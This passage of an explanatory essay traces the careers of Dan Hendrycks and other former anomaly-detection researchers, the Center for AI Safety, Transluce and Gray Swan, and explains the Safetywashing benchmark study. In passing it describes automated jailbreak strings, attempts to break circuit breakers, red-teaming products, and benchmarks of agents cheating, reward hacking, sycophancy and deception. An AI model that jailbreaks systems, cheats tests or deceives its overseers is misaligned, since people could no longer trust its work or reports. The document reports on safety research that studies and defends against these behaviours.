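The centre is best known for a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement has more than 700 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* page. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as Dawn Song and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

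Much of its other work supports people outside the organisation. Academics often can't afford the computing time for experiments on large models, so the centre gives them free use of its cluster. By the end of 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a review of the year, the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them that year. The cluster has since shrunk. The centre used to advertise 256 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, and its *Compute Cluster* page now lists 80. That is far too few to train a leading model but enough for experiments on existing ones.

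| Activity | Scale |
|---|---|
| Course on AI safety, ethics and society | 240 participants in 2024, now advertised as training more than 1,000 people |
| Newsletter | More than 24,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, three times as many as a year earlier |
| SafeBench, a competition to design safety benchmarks | $250,000 in prizes, 120 researchers registered in 2024 |
| Workshop on the safety of AI agents, December 2024 | 51 papers submitted, 34 accepted |
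| Student scholarships | $2,000 each |

The centre also published a textbook in December 2024 and added an introductory course on Coursera in 2026. A three-month fellowship supports research on how societies and institutions could respond to advanced AI.

The center's political arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The fund had more success in Congress, where it says its campaign helped secure $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested new models at the time.

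The center's research staff was small for an organisation with this reach. A funding request on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, listed the equivalent of 3.5 full-time researchers plus several interns. The request mentions a paper from March 2024, so it dates from that month or later. Outside collaborators did much of the work, so the people Hendrycks knew from his student years mattered more than they would have in a large laboratory.

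In November 2026 the centre publicly criticised Anthropic, one of the companies whose heads had signed its 2023 statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. It accepts that rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the centre had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the centre's role more modestly, as joining a coalition.

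The signatories disagree about much else. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Thomas Dietterich, who wrote the ImageNet-C and Outlier Exposure papers with Hendrycks, also signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written *Concrete Problems*. The researchers who shared an agenda in 2016 therefore no longer agree on what taking it seriously requires.

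### Money, company ties and criticism

The 2023 statement drew two objections. Some researchers said talk of extinction distracted from harm that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions. Others suspected that the statement was marketing, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias and misinformation among those that needed attention. This reply answers the first objection better than the second, because it does not cover the companies' reasons for signing.

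Critics have also questioned Hendrycks's independence from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of AI safety research. By one critic's count, the centre took about $13 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Hendrycks has denied being an effective altruist. The money shows that the movement's donors thought his plans were worth funding, but it doesn't make him a member.

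By 2026 he was attacking ideas common in that movement. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. (Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce.)

Hendrycks's work for AI companies raises a question about conflicts of interest. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He told Time that he expected Musk's resources to make xAI a top-tier developer, and that he would rather be there to advise on making its systems safe. To avoid a conflict, he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, the centre's partner on Humanity's Last Exam. He told Fortune (2024) that this role paid $12 a year.

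Pay is not the only concern, because an adviser can also come to share a company's outlook. The centre's work with Scale AI went well beyond advice. Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Its central proposal is that states should deter one another from a dangerous race by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

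In 2024 critics of SB 1047 had a stronger case because Hendrycks held a stake in Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from the bill he was promoting. He gave up the stake, but only after others had pointed it out.

It is unclear whether Hendrycks still advises any AI companies. SCAI's conference biography *Dan Hendrycks* (April 2025) still lists his xAI role. A web page from November 2026 reports that he no longer advises AI companies, but no statement from him confirming this has been found. The question matters more than it did in 2023 because the centre now campaigns against one of xAI's competitors.

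### What carried over from the detection work

Anomaly detection had some of the best marks in the 2021 agenda, so one might expect the centre to have worked on it. It has published almost nothing on the subject. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* page lists 38 technical papers, including those Hendrycks wrote before the centre existed, and labels most of them by topic:

| Topic label | Before 2022 | 2022 to September 2026 |
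|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 0 |
| Robustness | 8 | 8 |
| Machine ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Other topics or no label | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 13 | 25 |

The three papers labeled as detection are the softmax baseline, Outlier Exposure and the one that introduced the street-scene benchmark. The last dates from November 2019, and none of the 25 later titles on the list suggests a study of unfamiliar inputs. However, the list is incomplete, since it omits MMLU, and its labels can obscure detection work, since the paper with ImageNet-O, a detection benchmark, is labeled as robustness.

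Even the meaning of "robustness" changed around 2022, from mostly coping with foggy, blurred or cartoon images to mostly resisting people who try to trick a model into doing harm. HarmBench, from February 2024, is a standard set of tests for such attacks, and the centre reports that the US and UK safety institutes used it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The "circuit breakers" training method, from the same year, makes a model interrupt itself when it starts to produce dangerous output. Entrants in a competition with cash prizes needed 20,000 attempts to get past it.

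Circuit breakers do some of the work the 2021 agenda set out for detectors, since they stop a model before it does damage, but their makers know in advance which outputs they want to stop. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, also covers dangers chosen in advance. An anomaly detector is supposed to work even when nobody has specified the dangers. The centre dropped this harder problem in its own research and worked on dangers it could specify.

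CheatBench (September 2026) is one example of the change. The 2021 agenda proposed using anomaly detectors to catch models that exploit flaws in how people score their work. CheatBench addresses the same problem, but it does so by giving AI agents difficult assignments with chances to cheat, such as hidden answers, and examining what they did.

The agenda lasted longer than the detection research. The old cluster page listed *Unsolved Problems* (2021) as a source of suitable topics for applicants, so an outside researcher could still have asked for computing time to study detectors. SafeBench's four categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications, and the first three are headings from that paper. But none of the four cluster papers named in the 2024 review is about anomaly detection.

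The people are the strongest link between the detection work and the later papers. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of Outlier Exposure, appears on 15 of the 25. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes to measure AI against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, has 31 authors, including several veterans of detection research. Kimin Lee, Honglak Lee and Jinwoo Shin are three of the four people who wrote the 2018 Mahalanobis paper, and Sharon Li co-wrote both ODIN and the energy score. Although *A Definition of AGI* has nothing to do with detectors, Hendrycks could call on people he knew from that field, including former competitors whose methods had beaten his baseline.

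### Which came first

Hendrycks has named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as one influence on his decision to work on AI safety. The book argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could end human control over the future. According to press reports, he also encountered effective altruism in his first year at university and took part in a programme run by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He graduated in 2018, so his first year was probably 2014 or 2015, at least a year before the softmax baseline.

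If these accounts are right, the worry came first and led to the detection work. The 2021 agenda is consistent with this order. Its passage on anomaly detection cites Bostrom's paper on black balls when discussing research on new weapons, so Bostrom's influence appears in print as well as in interviews.

Most of this evidence, however, comes from long after the event. By 2021 Hendrycks was a safety researcher addressing other safety researchers, and people in that position tend to describe their early work as part of a plan. The best evidence from the time is the baseline paper's two citations of *Concrete Problems*, which show that he knew the agenda and thought it worth mentioning. GELU suggests that in 2016 he was also a talented student who worked on whatever looked promising. His early contact with effective altruism makes a safety motive likely, but doesn't show how much that motive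 influenced his choice of topic.

A worried student also had practical reasons to choose detection. Several problems in *Concrete Problems* needed simulated robots or human feedback, while the softmax baseline needed only public datasets and classifiers that took little compute to train. If detection had been less accessible, Hendrycks would probably have found another way into safety research. He had already published GELU with Gimpel, so he would have had a research record even without the baseline.

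There is a stronger case that the organisation depended on anomaly detection work. A nonprofit with 3.5 researchers needs collaborators, and Hendrycks met several of his while working on detectors and on image benchmarks in the same years. He also needed donors, who are more likely to back someone with a record in the field. His anomaly detection papers were part of that record, but by 2022 it also included MMLU, ImageNet-C and a research agenda. Hendrycks would therefore probably have founded a centre even without the detection papers, perhaps with different staff.

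## What became of the other researchers

Hendrycks has the best-known career of anyone who started in anomaly detection, so his career is poor evidence of what happened to the rest. Few people write profiles of researchers who published one paper on detectors and moved on. A fairer test is to pick some papers and find out what everyone who wrote them did next.

The list has seven papers from before 2020. Five are the softmax baseline, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, Outlier Exposure and ImageNet-C. The other two came from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. The deep ensembles method (2016) trains several copies of a network separately and averages their probabilities. If five copies of the cat-and-dog classifier are given a picture of an airplane, they might give "cat" 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%. Each copy is at least 80% sure of its own answer, but the average for "cat" is only 60%, so the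 disagreement is a warning. The likelihood ratio paper (2019) compares a model of the normal data with a model of the inputs' general background. One of its tests used bacterial DNA.

### Twenty-one authors

Twenty-one people wrote these papers. Each appears once in the table, in the first row that fits their last known post.

| Outcome | Number | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Founded a safety organisation | 1 | Dan Hendrycks |
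| Works on safety at a laboratory or institute | 1 | Mantas Mazeika |
| Academic | 8 | Thomas Dietterich, Honglak Lee, Kibok Lee, Kimin Lee, Sharon Li, Shiyu Liang, Jinwoo Shin, R. Srikant |
| Other industry | 3 | Mark DePristo, Kevin Gimpel, Balaji Lakshminarayanan |
| Unknown | 8 | Charles Blundell, Joshua Dillon, Emily Fertig, Peter Liu, Alexander Pritzel, Ryan Poplin, Jie Ren, Jasper Snoek |

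Some of these placements are less certain than others. Mazeika is in the second row because of his papers for the Center for AI Safety, but his job title is unconfirmed. Liang and the Mahalanobis paper's four authors held university posts in 2025 and may have moved since. Lakshminarayanan's Google staff page still places him in Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023. The page lists his subjects as uncertainty and out-of-distribution robustness, so a broad definition of safety would move him up two rows. DePristo founded a company, but it designs antibodies.

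The eight unknowns all worked at Google or DeepMind when their papers came out, and some may now work on safety there. The number of authors doing safety work at a laboratory or institute could therefore be from one to nine, or ten with Lakshminarayanan, which is too wide a range to support many conclusions. The number of founders, one among 21 authors (about 5%), is more reliable because people who start organisations usually want others to know.

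Hendrycks and Gimpel, who wrote the softmax baseline paper, had very different careers afterward. Gimpel taught at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago from 2015 to 2024, has been chief scientist at QuillBot, a startup that makes writing tools, and is now "working on something new". The research summary on his website covers language processing and doesn't mention anomalies. Writing the paper didn't turn Gimpel into a safety founder, so it probably isn't enough to explain why Hendrycks became one. The more likely explanation is that Hendrycks was a student already worried about AI, while Gimpel had a field of his own.

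Srikant, who co-wrote ODIN, took over the National Center for Supercomputing Applications on 1 January 2026, as American Bazaar reported. His interests include control theory and communication networks, according to the University of Illinois' *Rayadurgam Srikant* page. Sharon Li, who also co-wrote ODIN, continued to work on the subject. (She is not the Li who led the 2025 criticism of detectors.) She finished her doctorate in 2017, co-wrote the energy score in 2020 and got tenure at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2025. Her group now studies how to detect hallucinations, deception and unfaithful reasoning in language models. She also helped to found a workshop on uncertainty and robustness at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and was a programme chair of ICML itself in 2026.

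Li is probably the clearest example of a career built on detection. She is easy to overlook because she founded a research group instead of an organisation, but counting researchers by subject would put her beside Mazeika.

The choice of papers is arbitrary, and a different choice would give a different answer. CAOS, a street-scene benchmark also from 2019, would add Steinhardt and a second founder. A list with more research on uncertainty would include Yarin Gal of Oxford. According to OATML, Gal's research group, he did early work on measuring uncertainty in deep learning, then founded the Safeguards team at the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce. He now advises the AI Security Institute. Seven people wrote MMLU, including at least three founders, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Zou, although the benchmark draws on almost nothing from work on detectors.

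### Jacob Steinhardt and Transluce

Steinhardt launched Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, with Sarah Schwettmann in October 2024. He already had a long record in AI safety. His SCAI conference biography, *Jacob Steinhardt*, lists a Stanford doctorate, a research post at OpenAI and an associate professorship at Berkeley, along with AI alignment workshops and reading groups he helped organise.

Jacob Steinhardt worked on detection as a co-author of CAOS, but *Concrete Problems* came three years earlier. His other work from the period was mostly on robustness and benchmarks. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography on the site of another safety nonprofit, credits him with writing *Concrete Problems* and designing MMLU. That is generous, since the first had six authors and the second had seven, with Hendrycks as the lead. The biography doesn't mention detectors. This omission is weak evidence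 about what influenced him, but it suggests that his reputation rests on other things.

Transluce builds tools for examining AI models. *Introducing Transluce*, signed by its founders as Jacob and Sarah, describes plans for a search tool that could find cases where features related to deception are active inside a model but don't show in its output. Transluce's *Research* page now lists 29 reports. Eleven are about training specialised models to answer questions about other models' behaviour, and ten are evaluations.

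Five more investigate what AI agents do on the public internet. In October 2026, for instance, a volunteer described two automated workflows that had used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam. One had split its code across 42 web addresses, and nobody knows which model it used or who was running it.

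Looking for behaviour that nobody has described before is close to the original purpose of anomaly detection, and closer than most of what the Center for AI Safety now publishes. But people investigated strange events long before 2016, and these reports contain no evidence of a detector from that period.

Transluce's largest current project is a six-week pilot, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026). Its staff will work inside OpenAI and assess how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This project is more clearly connected to earlier work, because reward hacking was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. Steinhardt has therefore returned to the 2016 agenda, but to a different part of it.

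Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* page lists the forum's September 2026 letter, in which more than 200 people called on the leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work on site.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the forum's members are as independent as the letter requires. He points out that the same people appear on their boards. A board member of METR, another evaluator, was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also traces funding for many of the organisations to effective altruism.

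Shared advisers don't show that any finding is biased, but the lab's funding is more concerning. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. The donations had no conditions, and neither company paid Transluce directly, but the donors' wealth may depend on the companies it studies.

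Bak-Coleman's criticism also bears on the claim about careers. If he is right about where the money came from, Transluce grew out of a network of donors and researchers worried about AI. That network would have existed without the research on softmax scores.

### Andy Zou and Gray Swan AI

Zou earned his first two degrees at Berkeley under Song and Steinhardt, then began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. He co-wrote MMLU. In July 2023 he and his colleagues published an automated attack that gets language models to answer questions they would normally refuse by adding a string of odd characters to the request. Later that year he led a paper on reading and steering concepts in a model's internal numbers, with Mazeika and Basart among the co-authors.

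Zou became known for attacking models, so this work is closer to adversarial research than to anomaly detection. Someone designs an adversarial input to make a model fail, while an anomaly is only unfamiliar to the model. The two fields overlap, and the Mahalanobis detector was meant for both.

Zou co-founded Gray Swan AI with his two advisers. An April 2025 author biography, AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou*, listed him as chief technology officer. It is unclear whether he still has that job, because the company's funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), omits him. The announcement lists Fredrikson as chief executive and Kolter as chief scientist, though Kolter calls himself the company's chief technical adviser.

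The announcement, from May 2026, reports $40 million in new investment and more than 20 customers. Eleven recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, cite the company's work. It has three products:

- **Arena** is a running competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models.
- **Shade** is an AI agent that attacks a customer's models automatically, using strategies people have already tried.
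- **Cygnal** monitors a model in use and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's rules.

Like circuit breakers, Cygnal does some of the work the 2021 agenda proposed for anomaly detectors, but only for dangers that someone has specified. The customer writes down what to forbid, and the company trains the product on more than a million recorded attacks.

Link traces the company to more than ten years of research by Fredrikson and Kolter on how AI systems fail under attack. With that background, they could have founded a similar company without anyone from the Berkeley group. Zou connects the company to the earlier benchmarks, and he was already interested in safety when he came to Carnegie Mellon.

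Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, while OpenAI uses Gray Swan's products. Hendrycks, who briefly held a stake in Gray Swan, faced a similar conflict of interest over SB 1047. People who know how to test models for danger are scarce, and several of them advise, sell to and oversee the same few companies.

### Mazeika, Basart and Dietterich

Mazeika's career supports the claim best, though he did not found an organization. His early work was on anomaly detection. "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" lists him at the University of Chicago, with an email address at Gimpel's institute. Hendrycks had studied at the same university, and Basart took his doctorate there, so the group that people associate with Berkeley began partly among students in Chicago.

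Mazeika went on to work on CAOS, MMLU and most of the Center for AI Safety's recent papers. It's hard to say whether he stayed in safety research for the subject or to keep working with Hendrycks. He might have followed Hendrycks just as readily if they had started on another problem.

Basart's early work was mostly on robustness, with one clear exception, CAOS. He also helped make ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and MMLU. He still writes about safety. ML Anthology's publication list *Gal, Yarin* includes a 2026 paper that Gal and Basart co-wrote on managing the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Basart's current employer is less certain.

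Dietterich had been a prominent machine learning researcher for decades when this work began, so his career can't be a product of it. He had also come to anomaly detection independently. The Outlier Exposure paper cites a 2013 paper he wrote with Andrew Emmott and others on how to turn ordinary datasets into anomaly detection benchmarks of controlled difficulty.

This is a small piece of evidence for the claim about benchmarks. Five years later Dietterich and one co-author produced ImageNet-C, which also makes an ordinary dataset harder in measured steps. The ImageNet-C paper does not credit the older method, and a scale of severity is an obvious idea, but Dietterich had clearly learned how to build tests by working on anomalies.

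### Founders who built no detectors

*Concrete Problems* raised the same worry about unfamiliar inputs, but its six authors mostly worked on something else. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021. Olah is best known for studying what goes on inside neural networks, and Amodei for his work on large language models.

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the main model is trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. He founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and its evaluation team became METR in 2023. He later led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, then returned to the center as executive director in August 2026. None of the three researchers is known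 for an anomaly detector from before 2020.

Set beside the other two groups, the difference is large:

| Authors of | People | Founders of safety organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Seven papers on detectors and robustness, 2016 to 2019 | 21 | 1 |
| MMLU, 2020 | 7 | At least 3 |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | 6 | 4, or 2 without Anthropic |

Steinhardt is in both of the smaller groups. Whether Anthropic counts is disputed, because its founders gave safety as their purpose but it now competes to build the most capable models. Without Anthropic, the rate for *Concrete Problems* is a third, still well above 5%. MMLU's figure would drop to two if Gray Swan, which sells security to businesses, did not count either.

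Six people are too few to give a reliable rate, and they were not a random sample. They had jobs at leading laboratories and universities and had chosen to write about accidents with AI. But that choice makes the comparison informative. People who had declared an interest in safety often founded safety organisations, whether or not they worked on detectors, but people who worked on detectors without that interest rarely did.

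David Krueger, who wrote none of the seven papers, fits the same pattern. He trained in deep learning in Montreal, interned on DeepMind's safety team in 2018, and in 2025 founded Evitable, a nonprofit that wants an indefinite international halt to AI development. He also initiated the 2023 statement on extinction for which the Center for AI Safety is best known.

In 2022 Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an answer when a model reaches it for unusual reasons, even if the input looks ordinary. It was meant to catch, for example, a model that reports that a diamond is safe because someone has tampered with the camera. He came to the idea from a theoretical problem about how to find out what information a model has, so safety researchers would probably have returned to some form of anomaly detection even without the earlier tests of softmax scores on small photographs.

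### Grants and fellowships

Most of the funding for detection research did not depend on any view about AI catastrophe. According to her updates, Li received an award from the US Air Force's research office in 2022 and two grants in 2023, one from the National Science Foundation and one from the Office of Naval Research specifically for out-of-distribution detection. A navy has ordinary reasons to want a classifier that detects unfamiliar objects. Schmidt Sciences' *Sharon Li* page lists her under a programme on trustworthy AI. This support probably helped keep the subject going. In September 2025 her group had eleven papers accepted at NeurIPS, another of the main machine learning conferences.

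Funders who worry about catastrophe seem to have chosen people who were already working on the problem or concerned about it. The Future of Life Institute, which later supported ImageNet-C, gave Dietterich a grant in 2015 for a project on anomaly detection and explanation, two years after his paper on benchmarks. Open Philanthropy gave Hendrycks a fellowship after he had first encountered effective altruism.

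The institute also publishes profiles of researchers who answer the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" People with no interest in the subject are unlikely to answer, but the answers vary a good deal. Li, in *Sharon Li*, wrote about classifiers that give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs, such as a medical system shown a disease missing from its training data, and did not mention human extinction. Zou, in *Andy Zou*, argued that short-term problems like unreliable self-driving cars are not the only ones that need attention. The institute accepted both, so its selection criteria can't have been very strict.

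Even a grant to someone already committed can change a career. A doctoral student without a fellowship often has to work on whatever the adviser's grant covers. A fellowship lets the student spend several years on a subject that few professors would pay for, as anomaly detection for AI safety was in 2017. Fellowships may have mattered most by giving committed students time to build a publication record that later donors could judge.

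Measuring the effect of these awards would require comparing applicants who narrowly won them with those who narrowly missed, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The researchers on the list are no substitute for one. Gimpel left academia despite support from the National Science Foundation, Google, Bloomberg and Amazon, but he had never specialized in safety.

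## Whether these benchmarks measured safety or general ability

A benchmark can stay in use for years without making any AI system safer. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and MMLU all measure how many answers a model gets right, and developers can often raise that number by training a larger model on more data. In 2024 several of the people behind these benchmarks measured how many safety tests share this weakness, and found it in two of their own.

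### Benchmark culture

Benchmarks largely guide machine learning research. Someone publishes a test, a table ranks models by a single score, and researchers compete for first place. This culture is older than deep learning. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 1962, when a company published standard reports to help buyers choose between computers. In the 1980s, researchers at IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up common contests in speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained on the same public data, and a referee scored their entries. Researchers who used to update their results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

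Some safety researchers wanted the same for their own problems. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued that good benchmarks make a vague goal concrete and attract many researchers to it. Their running example was anomaly detection. They wrote that because people had started on it early, its methods were more mature than they would otherwise have been, and lawmakers might be able to require them in a crisis. The European aviation guidance is the closest thing to such a requirement so far, though it doesn't prescribe a particular detector.

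Safety researchers also argued in 2022 that datasets and people outlast methods. Deep learning made most earlier techniques for images and language obsolete. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that still mattered, but they could have built a dataset or trained students who later became professors. This advice is almost the same as the claim about the legacy of anomaly detection. ImageNet-C and MMLU were already successful by then, so the advice may have been a lesson from experience rather than the plan behind those benchmarks.

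The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide that Thomas Woodside helped Hendrycks draft, explains how to make a benchmark catch on. The benchmark should use a standard metric with a clear floor and ceiling, have a few thousand test items so that a 1% improvement is detectable, and be hard enough that models score low at first. Above all, it should produce as few numbers as possible, because researchers won't remember a dozen. MMLU fits this description well, since it averages all its subjects into one accuracy figure.

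Raji and colleagues object to this kind of summary. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to hold everything in the world, but has a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside. The early speech contests tested a task that somebody wanted a computer to do. ImageNet and GLUE, the two benchmarks that Raji and colleagues examine most closely, are presented as representing vision or language in general, but their creators assembled them from whatever was available. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test represents what it is supposed to measure.

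Their paper focuses on ImageNet and GLUE, but the criticism also applies to MMLU, whose questions came from free exam materials online. A model's MMLU score is an average over 57 subjects, so it depends on which subjects were included. The score still has some use, since a model that improves across law, medicine and mathematics has clearly learned something. But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model can do a lawyer's job or would behave safely while doing it.

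Researchers also disagree about whether benchmarks should be updated. The Center for AI Safety advises researchers to design tests that never need updating, so that scores stay comparable. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues for the opposite approach, citing aerospace and drug development, where people keep refining their measurements. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam support the second view, and its organisers eventually launched a version that they keep correcting.

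### How the Safetywashing study worked

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet against their performance at detecting anomalies. The more accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors, so part of the apparent progress on safety came from improvements in general ability. But some methods improved detection without improving accuracy, and extending the trend to a classifier with perfect accuracy gave a detection AUROC of only about 88%. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that safety researchers report how each new method affects both safety and general ability.

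Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this idea to dozens of benchmarks. Hendrycks suggested the study, and Mazeika was a co-author. Their title means presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. For language models, they worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU, and put each test on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
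2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models. This sum is the model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests.
3. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This compares only the order of the models. It is 100% if both orders are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

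Suppose five models take two tests of general ability and two safety tests (all invented):

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | −2.0 | 35% | 75% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0.0 | 50% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 20% | −0.5 | 42% | 55% |
| D | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 48% | 40% |
| E | 70% | 50% | 2.0 | 66% | 60% |

Both ability tests have a standard deviation of 14.1 points. Model B is 10 points below the average in knowledge and 10 above it in mathematics, so its rescaled scores are −0.71 and 0.71. When scores on two tests are positively correlated, the first principal component weights them equally, so B's capability score is (−0.71 + 0.71) ÷ √2 = 0.

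The correlation comes from the differences *d* between each model's two ranks:

correlation = 1 − 6 · Σd² ÷ (n · (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models. For truthfulness, only models B and D have ranks that differ from their capability ranks, by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 90%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −30%. A company could therefore advertise model E as the most truthful of the five when it is simply the most capable, but it couldn't pass off capability as resistance to jailbreaks in the same way.

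### What the correlations were

For context, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models and image models, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognises difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
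| ETHICS | Predicts common moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error, on MMLU | Confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the evidence is unclear | −37.3% |
| PGD | Resists tiny image changes chosen to fool it | −41.8% |
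| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For the image tests and calibration, "ability" means accuracy on ImageNet or MMLU instead of the capability score.

Two of the group's own benchmarks, ImageNet-A and ETHICS, are among the worst in the table. ImageNet-A may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 it ranked models almost exactly as ordinary ImageNet did. MMLU, the most successful benchmark in the claim, isn't in the table because Ren and colleagues, some of whom had helped make it, used it to measure general ability rather than safety.

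Ren and colleagues did not test ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. The 2019 paper that introduced ImageNet-C had supplied a partial remedy, the relative corruption error, which subtracts a model's errors on clean photographs from its errors on corrupted ones. Ren and colleagues complain that later researchers drifted away from such measures. The centre's advice to publish as few numbers as possible helps to explain why, since people tend to report the simpler score when a benchmark has two. Ren and colleagues cite the paper that introduced CLIP as evidence of this drift, which is an odd choice because that paper did compare accuracy on unusual images with accuracy on ordinary ones.

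The result for calibration is the best news for the detection work. RMS calibration error, which Outlier Exposure used in 2018 and MMLU borrowed, mostly measures something other than accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on the same questions. It combines two quantities:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p · (1 − p)

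Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. A lower score is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time and always states 100% scores 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. The second model has the better Brier score, although only the first is perfectly calibrated. RMS calibration error leaves out the second term, but its correlation with accuracy was still 47.9% on Physical IQA, a common-sense test, above the 40% line.

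Ren and colleagues wrote that they left out anomaly detection because it lacked well-established benchmarks. This is striking because their paper came eight years after the softmax baseline and had Hendrycks as a co-author. They also noted that detection researchers often compare methods on the same fixed model, so no one can win just by training a better classifier. Evidence from 2022 indicates that detection can also improve without a gain in accuracy. The case for counting the detectors as safety work is therefore stronger than the case for ImageNet-A, even though ImageNet-A stayed in wider use.

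### Weaknesses in the study

A benchmark can correlate highly with general ability and still measure something important. A medical model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues define safety research as work on goals that are separable from general ability, so improvement with scale counts against a benchmark almost by definition. Their better argument is that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that larger models won't fix.

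The sample was also small. Even if the 26 models had been independent, a measured correlation of 40% would have been compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 68%, and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The models also ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and almost any test that requires knowledge will separate models that differ so much in size. The correlations might be much weaker among leading models of similar ability.

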